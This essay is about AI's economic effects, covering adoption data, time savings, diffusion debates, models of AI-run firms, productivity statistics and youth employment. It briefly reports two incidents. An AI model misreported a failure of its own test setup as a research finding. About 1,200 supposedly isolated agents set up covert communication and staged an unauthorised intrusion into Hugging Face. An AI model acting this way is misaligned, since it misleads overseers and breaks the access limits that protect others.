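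These experiments measured what people did with AI that is now at least about a year old, mostly in jobs that employers had not redesigned around it. They are good evidence that early gains were real but modest. We can learn much less from them about agents that can finish a whole project, because the workers mainly used AI as an assistant.

### From exposure to hours saved

A job can be highly exposed to AI even if AI saves the worker much less time than its exposure suggests. Suppose a purchasing analyst has ten kinds of task and AI could speed up eight of them, which makes her job 80% exposed. Those eight tasks, such as comparing bids and drafting contracts, take 24 hours of her 40-hour week. The other two, negotiating with suppliers and meeting colleagues, take the remaining 16 hours.

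She gives all eight kinds of task to AI, and it produces usable work 60% of the time. Instructing the AI and checking its work take 30% as long as doing the task herself, whether or not the result is usable. When it isn't, she throws it away and does the task herself.

On a task that would take her ten hours, a success therefore saves seven hours and a failure costs her three. With six successes in ten, she saves an average of three hours per task, or 30%. In general:

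hours saved = hours spent on exposed tasks × (success rate − checking cost)

The checking share is the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work, divided by the time the task takes by hand. The analyst saves 24 × (0.6 − 0.3), or 7.2 hours a week. That is 18% of a 40-hour week, compared with an exposure of 80%.

| Success rate | Checking cost | Hours saved per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
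| 20% | 30% | −2.4 | −6% |
| 40% | 30% | 2.4 | 6% |
| 60% | 30% | 7.2 | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 19.2 | 48% |

In the first row, AI makes her slower, which is one way to understand METR's 2025 result. From the second row to the third, the success rate rises by half but the time saved triples. A model can therefore improve for years with little visible benefit and then become very useful within a few months. Even a perfect AI that needed no checking could save her only 24 hours, because she would still have the meetings and negotiations.

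The example is pessimistic in two ways, since a bad draft is often worth fixing and she can learn which tasks to keep for herself. If AI always succeeded at tasks that took up 60% of the exposed hours and always failed at the rest, she could give it only the first group and save about 10 hours instead of 7.2. But the formula assumes that she catches every mistake. If she misses an error in a contract, the damage appears later and may outweigh all the time she saved.

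### What people use AI for

Usage records can show which tasks people think are worth giving to AI. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used AI to match a million Claude conversations to tasks in O*NET. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of use in August 2025, education 12% and science 7%. Management tasks made up only about 3%, as did business and financial tasks, and both shares had fallen since the winter.

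The index also separates automation from augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it, sometimes after a few corrections. In augmentation, the two work on the task together, or the user asks for an explanation or for comments on her own work. The share of conversations in which people delegated a whole task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. That brought automation to 49% of conversations, slightly ahead of augmentation for the first time. But in Anthropic's January 2026 edition, which covers November 2025, augmentation was ahead again, by 52% to 45%.

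Businesses that build Claude into their own software automate much more. In the 2025 report, 77% of their use was automation, partly because software that sends Claude thousands of invoices isn't set up for a conversation about each one. These businesses also used Claude most for some of the more expensive tasks, which suggests they cared more about what it could do than about its price. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses depended on giving the model the background information it needed, which many firms don't have in a usable form.

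Delegation may have increased because models can finish more tasks, which would put the people who did those tasks at risk, or because users got better at delegating, in which case people who learn to do so may earn more. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They also cover only one company's models, and nobody knows how many of the results people used, corrected or threw away. The distinction between automation and augmentation is also unclear, because a conversation that ends with a complete report counts as automation even if the user then spends the afternoon rewriting it.

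### Why high scores don't always mean usable work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why AI can do very well on tests but less well at work. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare AI with people. Developers sometimes train models for particular tests.

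Epoch AI tried to avoid these problems by testing AI on its own work. In the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models, which a colleague who read only the conclusion could easily have believed.

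AI that meets 65% of the requirements may not save Epoch 65% of the work, because the missing 35% may be the hardest part and someone has to find the mistakes before fixing them. The newer models in Hong's November test also fell short. But once AI does a task well enough, an employer can hand the whole task over at once. Epoch had already dropped basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

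Several gaps have narrowed a lot since 2025. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 36% of failures involved incomplete work and 18% involved technical problems, such as corrupt files. Models have since become much better at operating ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on a test of computer use and took about 75 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes, according to the company.

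Programming tests have become more demanding too. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a change is good enough for a real open-source project to accept, which is close to the standard that slowed METR's programmers in 2025. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 42.8%. At a slightly lower effort setting, it cost an average of $6.72 per task. A programmer earns that in a few minutes, so it is often worth letting the model try first if checking is quick, even though it succeeds about half the time. Spending more doesn't always help, since at its maximum setting the model cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below.

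Invented facts, or hallucinations, were the best-known weakness of earlier models, and much of Frey's argument about the cost of checking rests on them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks the main gaps are no longer hallucinations or simple errors. Epoch's results suggest that the remaining problems are mostly with judgement. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, such as turning a promising research idea into a practical experiment. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, the model still produced a chart with far too much on it.

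The Center for AI Safety found that models also tend to overrate their own work, which is why it added the second agent to criticise them. A report with fewer obvious mistakes can even be harder to check, because a spelling error or an impossible date warns the reader to look more closely.

Mollick calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. But he points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. A site manager may spend the morning on drawings and invoices and the afternoon persuading two contractors to share a crane. If AI does the morning's work, she can spend more time with the contractors, but the building won't go up twice as fast.

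## Will AI take decades to spread, as electricity did?

Electricity took about 40 years to have a large effect on productivity, mainly because factories had to reorganise before they could use it well. The best-known argument that AI faces a similar delay is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

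Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, but they say the same of electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that it is unimportant. They reject only the idea, common to utopian and dystopian forecasts, that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent (far more capable than people at almost everything). They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities.

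### Speed limits between the laboratory and the workplace

The essay divides technological change into stages that move at different speeds. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which its use spreads and organisations adapt to it. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example. Building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

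In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage, and splits diffusion into an early and a late part.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | large language models | benchmarks | researchers crowd into the same few methods |
| Innovation | AI code editors | experiments on how much a product helps | unreliable models; the "last mile" from model to product |
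| Early adoption | people making simple apps with AI | surveys | time to learn; safety |
| Adaptation | software tailored to each person | economic indicators | changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Progress at one stage can therefore be weak evidence of progress at the next. Narayanan's example is the bar exam. AI can pass it, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

Narayanan argues that slow adoption also slows innovation, because AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. He cites self-driving cars, which took decades to develop. Recent progress in mathematics and programming counts against this argument, because developers can train models in those fields on problems whose answers a computer can check. The argument is more convincing for work whose results appear only once the AI is in use.

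The clearest case is safety-critical work, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to trail technical capability by decades because of institutions, organisations and regulation. Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of detecting rare mistakes. Suppose a hospital's AI tool makes a fatal mistake with one patient in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of finding no such mistake. The hospital needs far more experience with the tool before it can trust it, even if the tool's average test score improves.

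Radiology is Narayanan's main example of a job that has survived predictions that AI would replace it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later, radiologists' employment and wages were still rising, according to the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Narayanan says nobody seems to have identified a capability at which radiologists outperform AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, AI could match people on every task in a job and still not replace them. But cheaper scans may also have increased demand for radiologists, as cheaper cloth increased demand for factory weavers.

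Narayanan does expect that most knowledge work will eventually go through generative AI, as most of it now goes through the internet, and that people will spend much of their time specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He says the internet took a few decades to get there and had only small effects on productivity. This understates the productivity gains, given the boom that computers brought to the United States between 1995 and 2004.

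### What "normal" doesn't mean

Some readers thought Narayanan and Kapoor were telling people not to worry about AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they replied that normal technologies can have unpredictable social effects, as cars and social media did. Some of AI's effects had already surprised most observers, including the popularity of AI companions and cases in which flattering chatbots seemed to encourage delusions. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

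The guide also argues that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so people have many chances to influence the outcome. Many limits on AI's power come from laws, institutions and other people's decisions, so a model that improved its own design would still face them.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find this almost tautological. That makes it hard to dispute, but also means it can't support a forecast of decades on its own. Two people can agree that AI matters only once firms use it, while one expects that to take five years and the other forty. The forecast depends on how strong the limits are, which adoption data can partly answer.

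### AI use is broad but shallow

The best American data on workers come from a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports its results up to May 2026, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives related figures for the second quarter. The main source on businesses is a Census Bureau survey. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports its results up to early October.

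| American measure, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2% |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Work hours in which generative AI helped | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% |

The first row suggests that AI has already spread through the country, but the last two suggest that it has barely started to. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user, just like someone who works with agents all day.

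Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Most of that growth came from new users. Bick and colleagues find that the average time AI users spent using it at work stayed flat. The time savings are self-reported, and METR's study of programmers showed how wrong such estimates can be.

The share of businesses using AI is growing quickly from a low base. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% did in late 2025. The Census Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so later figures aren't comparable. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% eleven months later. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculates that recent use averaged 40.7% among firms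 with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24% among firms with fewer than 50.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms that had adopted AI (57%) used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Carollo and colleagues conclude that adoption is growing rapidly, although most American firms use AI little or not at all.

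### Counting users overstates diffusion

Bick and colleagues give a simple formula for how much AI raises output. For each task, it multiplies three numbers and then adds up the results:

gain in output = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of work × the share of workers who use AI for it × the productivity gain when they do)

Suppose everyone in one office uses AI, but only for email. If email makes up 5% of their work and AI makes them 20% more productive at it, the office's output rises by 1%. In a second office, only 30% of staff use AI, but they use it for half their work and it doubles their output on that half. That office's output rises by 15%, even though the first office has more than three times the adoption rate.

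The survey suggests that most of the American economy looks more like the first office. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. Nearly 80% of software developers and chief executives use it for work, compared with about 10% of practical nurses and 8% of receptionists. But workers use AI for only some of their tasks. Fewer than 3% of tasks in the survey have an adoption rate above 50%, and the highest rate is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

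Exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score used. Clerical workers use AI less than would be expected from their exposure, perhaps because of privacy rules and limited technical skills. People with more freedom in how they work tend to use it more. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits would produce these differences.

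Today's shallow use of AI may not last. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people who use it for one task are more likely to try it on others. People may have to make the effort of learning to use AI only once. If so, their use should deepen over time, although there is little sign of that yet, since hours per user have stayed flat.

### AI compared with earlier technologies at the same age

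Two years after ChatGPT's launch, generative AI had spread faster overall than the personal computer or the internet had at the same age, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). At work, it had only matched the personal computer, even though employers had to buy each computer, while most office workers could open a chatbot on a machine they already had.

By a rough comparison, AI is spreading several times faster than electricity did, even when measured by depth of use. In 1899, sixteen years after manufacturers began using electric motors, motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. About three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, workers were using AI in 6.3% of all work hours. The two figures measure different things, and many early motors only turned the shafts factories already had, but much of today's AI use also fits into old ways of working.

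Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technologies, thinks the pattern of generative AI adoption so far is "totally normal, and boring even". In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk he gave to historians in November, Vinsel describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and then people learn. Hype encourages people to experiment. A few early adopters show what is possible, and others try it and keep what works. Most people wait until a tool is clearly useful, easy to adopt and cheap enough, and in the end they trust their own experience more than the hype.

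Vinsel says people now know AI is useful for historical research. The survey data fit his account well, since people who use AI for one task seem to go on to use it for others. But he describes how a technology spreads, through information and learning, and leaves open whether that takes five years or fifty. He also treats top-down adoption as a decision by managers rather than workers. That can be faster, because a manager who hands a whole process to AI can change a thousand people's work without waiting for each of them to learn to use it.

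### Reasons AI could spread faster

Electricity needed power stations, cables and motors, whereas people can use AI over networks and on devices they already have. A developer can release a better model to every customer on the same day. Firms can also try AI without scrapping anything. Some factories kept steam power because it still worked and wasn't worth replacing, but few offices have equivalent equipment.

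Access alone doesn't produce adoption, though. Europeans can use many of the same models as Americans over similar networks, but *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption differs widely between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Part of the gap comes from differences in workers and firms. Adoption also depends closely on how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use.

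AI can also help with its own integration, which electric motors could not do. Much of the work of turning a model into a useful product is programming, such as connecting the model to a company's records, and programming is one of the things AI does best. An agent can also document an office's procedures or answer employees' questions about the new system. The need for integration should therefore slow AI's spread less as models improve.

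Software firms have been the first to test this, and code review became a new bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output didn't rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviewing code took longer, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. If people must approve every change, the code that agents write for their own integration can still be delayed by review.

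Derek Thompson, who admires the original essay, thinks the strongest challenge to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimates a 60% chance that AI will reach this point by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a self-improving model would face external limits. That is a good answer in the case of the hospital, because it would still need its trial.

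But it underrates how much capability affects adoption. In Bick and colleagues' model, a worker adopts AI for a task when the productivity gain outweighs the burden of adopting it, which can include learning the tool, getting permission and keeping data private. If that burden is equivalent to 20% of the task's output, an AI that improves output by 10% isn't worth adopting, but one that improves it by 100% is. Better models can therefore speed up adoption even if institutions don't change.

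Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan says chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to some AI systems. The post argues that such systems would think much as people do, and so would not be a normal technology. This is a fair objection to the title, but it doesn't affect how long AI will take to spread. The Industrial Revolution was also slow, so slow diffusion is not evidence that AI's eventual effect will be small.

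### Competence and coordination

The speed limits on organisations apply mainly to existing firms, which have to change how they work. They would matter less if firms built around AI could take the existing firms' customers. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a mathematical model to work out when that could happen. In the model, it depends on two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing, and coordination is how well workers, human or AI, work together.

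The paper's main example has two skills, and a team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

This average gives most weight to the weaker skill. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of only 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 in each skill, so the pair's competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 for both would beat either person working alone but lose to the pair. Copies of the same AI share its strengths and weaknesses, so adding more of them doesn't fill the gaps. Imas and colleagues call the human advantage "mosaic intelligence". It is one reason AI can outscore most individuals on tests while firms full of people stay competitive.

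Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but people spend more time in meetings and information gets lost as work passes between them. In the example, the firm size with the highest output per worker is:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

| Average coordination score | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (the paper's coders and writers) | 6 |
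| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| above 1 | no limit |

Improving competence makes each worker more productive without changing the best size for a firm. Improving coordination has a small effect at first and a very large one as the coordination score approaches 1. Above 1, a firm produces more per worker as it grows, so a single AI firm could supply an entire large market. People can't reach that level because their attention is limited, much of their knowledge is hard to pass on, and their goals differ. Copies of one AI model could share their complete working notes and might not have conflicting goals.

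According to Imas and colleagues, this helps explain why rapid progress in AI has changed the economy so little, because models have become much more competent but still coordinate poorly. They cite an interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. They also describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, set up their own message board. The agents then organised an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 700 of them took part. They count this as a failure of coordination because the agents weren't doing their assigned work, but the incident also suggests that large groups of agents can organise themselves without human managers.

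In the model, AI can displace workers slowly or suddenly. In one version, people and AI work in the same firm, and AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinators. As AI's skill scores rise from 3 to about 3.3, the firm gradually replaces all its coders and writers. In another version, people and AI work in separate firms, and AI's skills stay the same while its coordination improves. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. AI firms then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. Because this happens well before the score reaches 1, AI could cause a sudden change without coordinating perfectly, or even as well as the best people.

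Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. The numbers come from an invented economy of 14 people, and it is unclear whether AI will ever pass the coordination threshold. The model also compares the economy before and after each improvement in AI and leaves out the time in between. A real AI law firm would still need to get licences, insurance and clients, however well its agents worked together.

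That interval was long in British weaving, where handloom weavers' wages collapsed years before their numbers fell. AI firms could grow much faster than cotton factories did, because they need chips rather than mills. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt that the slow reorganisation of existing firms determines how fast AI spreads in every field. It is weaker evidence about medicine and law, where new firms face the same rules as existing ones.

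### How to tell slow diffusion from fast

The share of work hours in which AI helps is more informative than the number of users. That share has recently risen by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points a year. At that pace, AI would take 30 to 35 years to reach half of all work hours, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If the share instead keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach half in about eight years. The data so far fit both paths. The two would be easier to tell apart by mid-2030, when AI would help in about 12% of work hours on the slow path and 17 to 20% on the fast one.

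Earlier signs of fast diffusion would be users spending more hours with AI and nearly everyone using it for certain tasks. However, surveys may miss the most important change, because once an agent runs a process by itself, no worker is left to report using AI for it. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report cutting jobs if they used AI in many functions or had invested in it for their operations. After accounting for those factors, they found no clear link between job cuts and employees' use of AI for individual tasks. Growth in the number of firms that use AI in many functions or invest in it for their operations would therefore be a more important sign than another rise in the number of people with chatbots.

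In the latest Census figures that Tabarrok reports, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the previous six months. Such steady employment is weak evidence for slow diffusion, because both sides could have expected it at this stage. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. In one version of the model, when AI about as capable as an average person arrives, coders' and writers' pay falls by 30% but everyone keeps their job.

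For software, the most useful sign that AI is spreading quickly would be firms releasing much more of it as their programmers write more code, because that would mean they had found a way to review AI's work quickly. For office work generally, it would be the success of new firms with few employees and many AI agents, especially if they took customers from large competitors. If such firms are still rare in 2030 despite much better models, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly.

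Hospitals, courts and insurers will probably change last. If, within a few years, regulators and insurers began to accept AI decisions without a human signature across much of medicine, the strongest part of the case for slow diffusion would fail. If they still required signatures in 2040 for tasks AI had long done better than people, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about those fields, even if most other office work had changed completely.

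## Do economic statistics show an AI revolution yet?

So far the statistics show a large investment boom and little else that is clearly due to AI. In a Federal Reserve paper published on 12 November 2026, Carollo and colleagues find small effects on American productivity and small, mixed effects on employment. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of the rise came too early for generative AI to explain it. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, and two more quarters of productivity data and several new studies of employment have come out since then.

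### Productivity since the summer

American labour productivity outside farming and government was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is close to the average since the Second World War and well below the roughly 3% a year of the computer boom. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher figure for the third quarter alone, but 3.6% is an annual rate. Productivity rose by about 0.9% in those three months, after growing at an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters. In manufacturing, where electricity had its largest measured effect, the third-quarter rate was 0.3%.

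The longer upturn began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when hardly any firms were using it. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, February 2026) examined which industries had pushed productivity above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, and found that a small group accounted for most of the gains. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of American manufacturing industries. Since late 2022, productivity has tended to grow faster in industries that used more AI, but AI use explained little of the overall change.

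Some economists do see early signs of AI in the figures. Alex Imas, one of the economists behind the model of human and AI firms, tracks the evidence in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* He first wrote that the gains found in experiments were not yet showing up in national data, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to those data. The former White House economist Jason Furman also believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) he calls the signs debatable and says you have to squint to see them.

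Even a historically important effect would be hard to see in the statistics yet. In Bick and colleagues' survey, workers estimated that AI was saving 2.2% of all work hours by mid-2026. If they had turned all that time into extra output, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's launch, more than electricity added in its best decade. The true figure is probably much lower, because people misjudge how much time they save and, as in the experiment at 66 companies, don't always use it to produce more. A contribution of 0.2 or 0.3 points would be easy to miss when measured productivity growth can move from 1.6% to 3.6% in a quarter.

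### Why the productivity measures disagree

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, by economists at the San Francisco Fed, estimates how likely it is that the United States has entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth. The probability is relatively low based on total factor productivity, which they consider the more fundamental measure, and higher based on labour productivity. They suggest that heavy investment in AI may help explain the difference, since extra equipment raises labour productivity but not total factor productivity.

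Total factor productivity can mislead too, because it rises when firms work their existing staff and machines harder. A restaurant that serves 60 dinners instead of 50 with the same cooks and ovens is more productive that evening, but it hasn't improved its methods. The San Francisco Fed therefore also publishes a version of the measure adjusted for utilisation, meaning how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

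Suppose, with invented numbers, that labour productivity rises 2.1% and total factor productivity accounts for 1.3 points of that. If 0.8 of those 1.3 points come from busier staff and machines, only 0.5 points are left for better technology and methods.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5% a year over the period it examines, but that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for utilisation. A separate adjustment based on hours worked leads to the same conclusion. The paper also finds that the current data look nothing like those from the internet boom.

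The adjustment is useful but uncertain, since economists infer effort from related data, such as changes in the hours each employee works, rather than measuring it directly. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted in a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), that American firms added almost no jobs during 2025. Existing staff therefore produced nearly all the growth in output that year. They may have worked harder or had better tools, and it is difficult to tell the two apart from output and hours alone.

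Surveys of companies have a similar problem. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives believed AI had raised their firms' productivity by more than the researchers could measure. The gains also seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. This mildly supports the comparison with electricity, which eventually did much more than cut factories' fuel bills.

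### Building data centres and using AI

A data centre can raise GDP through construction spending while the work lasts, and then for years by making other businesses more productive. Railways did both, first through track-laying and then by carrying other businesses' goods. Only the productivity gains would put AI in the same class as electricity, but so far the construction spending is much easier to find in the statistics.

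The construction boom is enormous. Furman puts American spending on data centres, and on the computers and communications equipment inside them, at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is already a larger share than the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s reached. Yet he estimates that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports do not count towards American GDP:

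GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million, so US GDP rises by $25 million. The other $75 million adds to the output of the countries that made the equipment.

Furman applies the same reasoning to the whole boom. By the third quarter, spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, including about 90% of the spending on computers but only 10% of the spending on construction. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. He then uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the knock-on effects, including the central bank raising interest rates in response to extra demand. These effects don't change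 the result much.

The result depends heavily on the import share. Carollo and colleagues put it at about half, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差*, 2026). With that share, Furman's 1.3% would directly add about 0.65% to GDP instead of 0.3%. But Furman thinks trade data point to a share even higher than 75%.

Rising share prices have mattered about as much as the construction, because they make households richer and more willing to spend. Furman estimates that construction and share prices together have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. This extra spending depends on investors' expectations, so it could disappear before anyone finds out how useful AI is.

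Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year, after adjusting for construction costs. Data centres may have caused part of these declines by pushing up interest rates and competing for electricians and equipment, though factory building could have slowed anyway.

The boom has also raised prices. Prices in one category of consumer goods, which includes computers, software and video equipment, rose almost 8% in the year to March 2026, according to 金融界's account of the Federal Reserve paper. They had fallen by about 3% a year over the previous three years. *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, expects any productivity gains that could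 lower prices to come later, but he gave no date.

Imported chips can still make American firms more productive once the chips are in use, so a small effect on GDP during construction isn't evidence that AI will have a small effect later. A large effect during construction wouldn't have been evidence of an AI revolution either, because people would have earned wages building data centres even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

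### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most striking employment results concern young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6% among 22- to 25-year-olds but rose by 6 to 9% among older workers.

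Firms that employ many young programmers might have cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates. The economists therefore compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm at the same time, so that cuts affecting all of a firm's jobs equally would not change the result. They still found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, and they found no significant fall for older workers.

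The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%, meaning that 81 young people hold exposed jobs for every 100 who would if those jobs had kept pace with less exposed ones. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it is largest where people use AI mainly to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses across the whole economy.

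Experience may protect older workers because much of what they know is not written down. A new graduate's knowledge comes largely from textbooks and courses, which AI models also learn from. A programmer with 15 years at the same company knows why the billing system has two customer databases and whom to ask before deleting one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are also more cautious about the cause in the revision, calling their findings early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks after controlling for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI. 冷眸 (2026) notes in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, on the Chinese site Huxiu, that the gap was about 15% in July 2025 by the same measure, but that the newer results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers account for each firm's overall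 hiring.

Unemployment figures haven't shown the same damage. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate to study June to August 2026. They chose those months because new graduates are looking for work then and AI use had become common enough for an effect to show. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made recent graduates' rate almost two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

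Both results could be correct. A graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a nursing assistant widens the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations without adding to unemployment. She may still lose a lot of future pay. Fairlie and Wu's evidence makes a general collapse in graduate employment unlikely, but it is weaker on whether AI has closed off particular careers.

### Two Danish studies and a French one

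Denmark has unusually good data because researchers can link surveys about AI to government records of everyone's jobs and pay. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in late 2023 and 2024. The first version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They compared how pay and hours changed for workers who used chatbots and those who didn't, and did the same for workplaces.

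*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that chatbots had changed a lot of work in the occupations it studied. Most employers had encouraged or organised their use, workers reported benefits, and new tasks had appeared. But the paper found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates rule out changes of more than 2% two years after adoption. The results were the same for early adopters and people in early-career jobs.

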